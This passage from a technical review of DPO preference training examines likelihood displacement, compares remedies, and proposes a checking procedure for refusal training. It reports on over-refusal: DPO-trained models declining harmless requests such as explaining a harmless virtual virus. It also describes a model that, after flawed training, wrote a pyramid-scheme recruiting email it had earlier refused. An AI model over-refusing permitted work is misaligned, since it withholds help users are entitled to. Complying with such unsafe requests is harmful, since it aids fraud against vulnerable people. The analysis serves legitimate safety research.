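The gains depend on ρ. On Anthropic-HH, a ρ of 0.0001 gave a higher win rate against the SFT model than ordinary DPO did, but 0.00001, 0.001 and 0.01 all gave lower ones. Picking the best of several values will exaggerate the benefit if the same test is used for tuning and comparison. The theory treats the pull and the push separately, so it leaves out the cancellation between them. It also leaves out any change in the features. The method may help for more general reasons, since the trained model ended in a flatter region of the loss, which often goes with better performance on new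 data.

### Comparing the remedies on the same data

*Gradient-Gated DPO* contains one of the few direct comparisons, using Pythia-410M trained on 5,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH with β = 0.1. The table shows the average change in log-probability from the SFT model. "Unrelated" covers answers to other prompts, random sentences and shuffled text.

| Method | Gap Δ | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
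| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| SFT on both responses, then DPO | 8.86 | −12.20 | −23.26 | −20.27 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.40 | −25.07 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −6.74 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO, sequence-level | 8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | 8.90 | +1.30 | −7.60 | −3.86 |

Some of the improvement in the last four rows may come just from a smaller gap. In many DPO runs, the chosen response's probability rises before it falls, so an earlier DPO checkpoint with a gap of about 8.5 might also show little or no fall, but the table does not include one. IPO and sequence-level Gate-DPO are easier to compare because they reached the same gap. Gate-DPO raised the probability of the chosen responses, while IPO lowered it, and unrelated text lost much less probability under Gate-DPO, so the gate does more than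 limit the gap.

Ren and Sutherland found SFT on both responses effective, reporting that other responses fell more slowly and that the outputs improved. They did not report that the chosen responses stopped falling, so the result in the table need not contradict theirs. The table is consistent with their first finding, since unrelated text fell by 20.27 instead of 27.55. The extra SFT also changes the starting point, so equal falls need not lead to equal final likelihoods. *Gradient-Gated DPO* counts the method as a failure because it judges success mainly by the chosen response.

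DPO-Shift's result probably depends on its coefficient, f. *Gradient-Gated DPO* describes DPO-Shift as accepting a smaller gap to make the chosen response more likely, but in this run the gap and the chosen response's likelihood both stayed close to those of DPO, as would be expected if f were near 1. The paper does not report f, so we cannot conclude from this result that a stronger setting would fail.

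There are also reasons for caution about the numbers themselves:

- In a separate set of runs with the same training budget, the chosen responses fell by 4.84 under DPO and rose by 3.50 under sequence-level Gate-DPO. The paper's definition of the chosen change includes paraphrases and other variants, so the two sets of figures may average over different texts.
- For SFT on both responses, the changes in the chosen and rejected responses imply a gap of 11.06, but the paper reports 8.86. In every other row, the figures agree to within rounding.
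- IPO's gap of 8.48 is well above its target of 5, although its loss should pull pairs back once they pass the target.

The comparison also omits the simplest anchors, DPO-Positive and an added SFT term. When the gate is nearly closed, the loss is close to SFT on the chosen response, so either anchor might achieve much the same result.

Gate-DPO's advantage over DPO extended to other models. Gate-DPO made the chosen responses more likely in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. Ordinary DPO did not always make them much less likely. For LLaMA-7B, the change was −0.06 on Anthropic-HH and +1.13 on UltraFeedback, so not every run needs a remedy.

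The main drawback is weaker suppression of the rejected responses. With Pythia-410M, they became less likely by 7.31 instead of 26.35. With LLaMA-7B, the 10th-percentile gate made them slightly more likely than before training, and combining the gate with SFT on both responses made them more likely by 2.17. *Gradient-Gated DPO* treats a smaller fall in the likelihood of rejected responses as an improvement, but it may be a worse result for a developer who is training a model to stop giving dangerous answers.

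The threshold τ also needs tuning. In the separate runs, the sequence-level gate failed to raise the likelihood of the chosen responses when τ was below 0.05. Higher values raised it more, up to 0.20, the highest tested, so this likelihood alone is not enough to choose the best τ. Changing the sharpness α made little difference, and the method added less than 5% to the training time.

The evidence that Gate-DPO improves outputs is weak. GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 compared answers to 30 prompts, and gated models won 52.0% to 68.7% of the time in all 32 comparisons with their ungated versions. The comparisons used the same prompts, so they are far from independent, and with 30 prompts a win rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points. The judges chose the answer closer in meaning to a reference answer, which did not always favour good writing. In one example, a DPO answer described the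 sea as "flat" more than 50 times, and GPT-5.4 preferred it to an off-topic answer from the gated model.

Across these studies, logits-SAM and SFT on both responses have the best evidence of improved outputs, but neither has the best evidence of keeping the chosen responses likely. Cal-DPO and Gate-DPO do well at that but have little or no comparable evidence of output quality. A developer should therefore test a remedy on the task itself and compare it with a DPO checkpoint that has a similar gap.

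### What to try for each symptom

| Symptom | What to try first | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected responses are very unlikely before DPO starts | On-policy pairs, or SFT on both responses if the rejected ones are acceptable answers | Sampling and judging new pairs, or teaching the model weaker answers |
| The fall is worse after longer SFT | An earlier SFT checkpoint | The model may not have learned the task or format |
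| Chosen responses fall on pairs that differ by a few words | DPO-Positive, or a mask that leaves out the shared tokens | A new coefficient to tune; masking is largely untested |
| Reliable chosen answers, such as correct solutions, become less likely | A small SFT term or DPO-Positive | Rejected responses may also rise |
| The gap keeps growing while outputs get worse | Earlier stopping, then IPO or SquaredPO | Less improvement over the starting model |
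| Unrelated text falls sharply and greedy-token likelihood rises | Gate-DPO or logits-SAM | Tuning τ or ρ; Gate-DPO also suppresses bad answers less |
| Many rejected responses are nearly as good as the chosen ones | MaPPO or DPO-Shift | Reliable reward estimates, or a coefficient to tune |
| Rejected responses become more likely | A weaker anchor, or a gate that closes later | Chosen responses may start to fall again |

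## Judging whether the fall does harm

Every remedy for the fall has a drawback, such as weaker suppression of bad answers or an extra coefficient to tune. Before choosing one, a developer needs to know whether the fall does harm in their particular run. That depends on which responses gain the lost probability.

Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. In their one-prompt experiments, a shift from "Yes" to "yes" was benign, while a shift from "No" to "Yes" was catastrophic. Many real cases fall between the two, because the responses that gain probability may be only slightly worse. A single run can also produce both kinds of displacement on different prompts.

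### When a fall is acceptable

Any one long response has a tiny probability. A log-probability of −100, for example, is a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so no user would ever see that exact text, even before training. If training lowers the log-probability to −112, the fall matters only as a sign that other good answers may have become less likely too.

The chosen response is often just the better of two imperfect answers. In that case, even the exact solution of the objective behind DPO can make the chosen response less likely. That solution multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/β)/Z, so a response becomes less likely whenever its reward r is below β log Z. In this example, β is 1 and the model can give three answers, one of which is missing from the preference data.

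| | Reward | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 0 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Chosen | 1 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Unlabelled | 2 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The chosen answer becomes slightly less likely because a better one becomes more likely, which is what the developer wants. If the unlabelled answer had a reward of −2, the exact solution would instead raise the chosen answer's probability to 0.72. The preference pair is the same in both cases, so the data DPO trains on does not determine which outcome is right.

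Razin and colleagues point out that developers have improved instruction following and benchmark scores with DPO, which suggests that displacement is often benign in general chat training. This evidence is indirect, because a higher score shows only that a run did more good than harm. The same run might have scored even higher without the fall.

### When the chosen response should stay likely

A fall in the chosen answer's probability is more likely to do harm when the model has few other answers as good. A classification label or a tool call may have only one acceptable wording, in which case most of the probability it loses goes to wrong answers. Expert demonstrations carry a similar risk if the model cannot yet produce work of that quality. Squeezing moves probability to outputs the model already favours, and these will usually be worse than the expert's.

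Verified solutions, such as programs that pass their tests, are less simple to judge because a problem usually has many correct solutions, and one can become less likely while others become more likely. The total probability of giving a correct solution should not fall. A developer can estimate it by sampling many solutions before and after DPO and running the tests on each. This is worth checking because in the coding experiments by Yin and colleagues, even programs more efficient than the chosen ones became less likely.

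### The refusal experiment

In the best-known case of harm, Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, though both models already refused most of them. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, which tests for such refusals. The researchers removed 15 of its 450 basic prompts, trained on 85% of the rest (about 370), and kept the others for testing.

The pairs were on-policy. Each model generated two answers to every prompt, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or non-refusals. A refusal always beat a non-refusal. When both answers had the same label, a separate reward model picked the better one. Because the models were already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts.

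One epoch of DPO at β = 0.1 made both models much less safe. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. The drops were similar on the test prompts. One prompt was a request for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Llama's two original answers were short refusals that ended with the same offer of other help, but after DPO the model wrote the email.

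Razin and colleagues attribute the drop to the similarity of the paired answers. Two refusals share much of their wording and meaning, so lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other, and unsafe answers become more likely. When they trained only on pairs of two refusals, refusal rates fell about as much as with the full dataset.

However, refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs in which neither response was a refusal. The chosen responses in those pairs were unsafe answers, and they became less likely too. If probability simply moved away from the responses in the pairs, refusals should have become more likely. Other unsafe answers may have gained probability instead, or part of the drop in refusals may come from a general loss of safety behaviour during fine-tuning. Razin and colleagues cite earlier findings that SFT on seemingly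 harmless data can make a model less safe.

### Comparing the remedies

The researchers tested three ways to prevent the drop:

- keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, which measure how similar the model's representations of the two responses are;
- adding an SFT term to the loss;
- replacing the pairs with "gold" ones, in which a human-labelled refusal beats a human-labelled non-refusal, both written by a range of other models.

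The table shows the average change in the chosen responses' log-probability over the training set.

| Training | Gemma-2B-IT | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Large drop |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | No drop |
| DPO on gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | No drop |
| DPO on the filtered 5% | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

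The filtered runs improved refusals more than the SFT term did, although their chosen responses became far less likely. The lost probability probably went to other refusals, which would make the displacement benign by the paper's definition. The SFT term kept the chosen refusals likely, so someone who judged these runs by the chosen log-probability alone would have preferred it.

The filter mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one non-refusal, the pairs that show the model what to change. But it also shortened training, because keeping 5% of the 370 pairs left about 18, less than one batch of 32, while the full dataset gave about 12 updates. Keeping up to 15% worked equally well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. The paper reports no run on a random 5% of the pairs, which would show how much of the benefit came from making fewer updates. Fewer updates could explain why refusals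 did not fall, but not why they rose.

It is also hard to tell whether the gold pairs succeeded because they contrast the two kinds of answer clearly or because the researchers trained on them with a learning rate five times lower. These pairs were off-policy, so responses from other models need not cause harmful displacement if the two answers differ in the right way.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, object that filtering discards pairs that may contain useful information. Their method, ComPO, keeps pairs whose responses have similar likelihoods under the reference model, but doesn't apply the DPO loss to them. It makes small random changes to the model's output layer, checks whether each change makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines these yes-or-no results into an update. They report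 better results than existing methods on several model families, including Qwen3 and Gemma-3. For safety data, a simpler option is to discard pairs in which both responses are refusals, since the labels already identify them.

### How far the result extends

The experiment used a small dataset, two models from 2024 and a high learning rate. For the on-policy pairs, Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and chose the largest one that still reduced the loss over the epoch. That rate, 5 × 10⁻⁶, was 50 times higher than the one in their CHES ranking tests. They do not claim that DPO usually has this effect.

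No published study appears to have repeated the experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026. Luo and colleagues ran a similar on-policy test, also on Gemma-2B-IT, and the refusal rate fell only slightly. The large drop may therefore depend on the details of the training.

Safety training on newer models can work well when each pair contrasts a safe answer with an unsafe one. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, trained eight base models with SFT on general instructions and then with DPO on such pairs. They also tested their own loss, Suan, which penalises any change in either response's log-probability from the reference model. The next table gives the percentage of SORRY-Bench prompts that led to unsafe answers and a language model's 1-to-5 rating of helpfulness on AlpacaEval prompts.

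| Model | Measure | SFT | DPO | Suan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Unsafe answers | 38.9% | 3.2% | 10.4% |
| | Helpfulness | 4.31 | 4.28 | 4.35 |
| OLMo-3-7B | Unsafe answers | 42.3% | 5.2% | 11.2% |
| | Helpfulness | 4.22 | 3.88 | 4.30 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Unsafe answers | 38.3% | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| | Helpfulness | 4.37 | 3.58 | 4.33 |

DPO greatly reduced unsafe answers on all eight models, so these runs show no sign of the reversal. But it did a different kind of harm, lowering helpfulness in all 24 combinations of model and test and making the models refuse more harmless requests. For example, the DPO version of Mistral-12B refused to explain how to create a harmless virtual virus for educational purposes.

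Cherednichenko and Klypa attribute these side effects partly to displacement. They plot the likelihood of the chosen responses only for Gemma-2, where it clearly fell during DPO training. Gemma-2 also lost more helpfulness on the AlpacaEval prompts than any other model, but one model is not enough to link the two declines. Suan kept likelihoods closer to the reference model and preserved helpfulness, but it also left more unsafe answers, so both results could come from Suan changing the model less overall.

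Refusal rates can also fall when the training data has nothing to do with safety. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares two versions of a model, one trained on ordinary web text near the end of pretraining and the other on safety data. After DPO on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the refusal rate on unsafe prompts fell by 9.1 percentage points in the web version and 6.8 in the safety version. Displacement is one possible cause. Another is that the site's users may prefer answers that comply.

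### Repetition, lost diversity and long runs

Repetitive text is the harm least clearly linked to squeezing. Ren and Sutherland suggest that a model is more likely to repeat phrases when its next-token distributions have become more peaked. They measured this peakedness through greedy-token likelihood but did not measure repetition. Repetition also has other causes, since Holtzman and colleagues, whom they cite, described it in 2020, three years before DPO. The Mistral-12B refusal above, from a DPO model, contained the same two sentences twice, but isolated examples do not show how often this happens or why.

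The evidence on diversity is better but still mixed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two models, Think and Instruct, that went through the same three stages of training. Think lost most of its diversity during SFT, and DPO then changed little. Instruct's outputs were still varied after SFT, but DPO narrowed them sharply. The paper attributes DPO's small effect on Think to small gradients, because both responses in a pair were already near the model's most likely output.

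This result is compatible with the squeezing account but isn't specific evidence for it. In that account, a peaked distribution makes squeezing worse, but squeezing is strong only if the rejected response is also unlikely, and in Think the rejected response was not unlikely. Some loss of diversity can also occur when training works as intended, because the exact solution of DPO's objective shifts probability towards high-reward answers, which tends to narrow a model's outputs.

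Whether the loss of variety does harm depends on the use. A model can refuse every dangerous request in the same words without any problem. The same narrowing would do harm in creative writing, or in programming tasks where a developer samples many attempts and keeps one that works.

Falling win rates are the most direct sign that a long run has made outputs worse. When Pipano and colleagues trained summarisation models for four epochs, DPO's summaries got steadily worse, but SquaredPO's did not. SquaredPO also lowered the probability of the chosen responses less. In direct comparisons, its summaries were significantly better than DPO's from two epochs on.

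This does not establish that displacement caused the decline, because general overtraining would produce the same pattern. Chosen responses had already become less likely after one epoch, when DPO still performed slightly better than the original model. SquaredPO also stops suppressing rejected responses early, so it changes the model less in every respect.

The best evidence that squeezing itself harms outputs is still Ren and Sutherland's test, in which SFT on both responses weakened squeezing and the judges preferred the resulting answers. But the baseline may just have passed its best checkpoint sooner. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare models with the same gap Δ but different amounts of squeezing.

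### A checking procedure

This procedure uses likelihoods to find where a model has changed and sampled outputs to decide whether the change is harmful.

1. Before training, set aside prompts that are not in the training data. For each one, collect a chosen and a rejected response, at least one other good answer and one clearly bad answer. Add some unrelated text, such as answers to other prompts and shuffled words.

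2. At the start and at regular intervals, record the log-probability of each type of response separately, along with the reward margin and greedy-token likelihood. It is reassuring if the other good answers gain while the chosen one falls. If the bad answers gain on the good ones, pause the run and look at samples. If unrelated text falls while greedy-token likelihood rises, the model is concentrating its probability, and repetition and diversity need a closer check.

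3. Sample several answers per prompt from the reference model and the trained model, with the settings that users will have. Calculate the log-probability of every answer under both models, sort the answers by how much they gained, and read those at the top. Answers sampled from the trained model will on average have gained probability, so the gain alone is not a warning sign.

4. Ask people or a judge model to compare the answers that gained most with the chosen responses, without showing which is which. Count the much worse answers separately, because a good average can hide a few prompts on which the model has reversed its behaviour.

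5. Test the behaviour that the training was meant to change, and also the opposite failure. For refusal training, this means both unsafe requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous. Include a general test of quality. At β = 0.01, Cherednichenko and Klypa found that the quality of DPO outputs collapsed so badly that the rate of unsafe answers no longer said anything about safety.

6. Use enough prompts and attempts. With 65 test prompts and a refusal rate near 75%, the standard error is about 5 percentage points. That is enough to detect a drop of 40 points but not one of 5. With 1,000 prompts, it is about 1.4 points. Repeated attempts matter because a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *MCP Safety Training* (2025) used DPO to teach models to refuse disguised attacks on systems that give them access to software tools. Average refusal rates were 3.8 times as high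 as the rates under its strictest measure, by which even the best model failed on two thirds of the attacks.

7. Measure how many answers repeat a sentence and how many different answers the model gives to the same prompt. Compare both figures with the reference model's.

8. If something has become worse, run the same tests on earlier checkpoints. If a checkpoint with a smaller gap has the benefit without the harm, stop training there. If the harm appears as soon as the gap starts to grow, the preference pairs are a more likely cause than the length of training.

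### Two runs with the same margin

Methods that reach the same margin can change likelihoods very differently. In the comparison in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, IPO and the sequence-level gate reached the same margin, but IPO lowered the probability of unrelated text far more. The paper calls the gate's pattern healthier, but likelihoods alone cannot show which model behaves better.

Two hypothetical runs train the same model to refuse unsafe requests, both with β = 0.1. Every pair in run A contrasts a refusal with an unsafe answer, while most pairs in run B contain two refusals. The likelihoods in the table come from held-out pairs of the same kind as each run's training pairs, and the refusal rates come from 300 new requests of each type.

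| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in chosen log-probability | −12 | −3 |
| Change in rejected log-probability | −32 | −23 |
| Log-ratio gap Δ | 20 | 20 |
| Reward margin | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Change in greedy-token likelihood | +8 | +3 |
| Change for unrelated text | −9 | −2 |
| Unsafe requests refused | 75% → 88% | 75% → 58% |
| Harmless requests refused | 6% → 7% | 6% → 4% |

The margin does not distinguish the runs, and the other likelihoods look better for run B. The likelihoods of its chosen responses and of unrelated text have hardly changed, and its distributions have become only slightly more peaked. But run B made the model less safe, and the drop of 17 points is far larger than sampling error could explain. The answers that gained the most probability in run B are detailed replies to unsafe requests, so the displacement is catastrophic even though it is small.

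In run A, the answers that gained most are shorter refusals that are just as clear as the chosen ones. The displacement is large but benign, and the refusal rate on harmless requests has barely moved. The fall in unrelated text is still a reason to test the model's general quality before release. If quality has held up, the developer can keep run A without correcting the fall. For run B, the developer should remove the pairs with two refusals, retrain from the reference model and repeat the refusal test.
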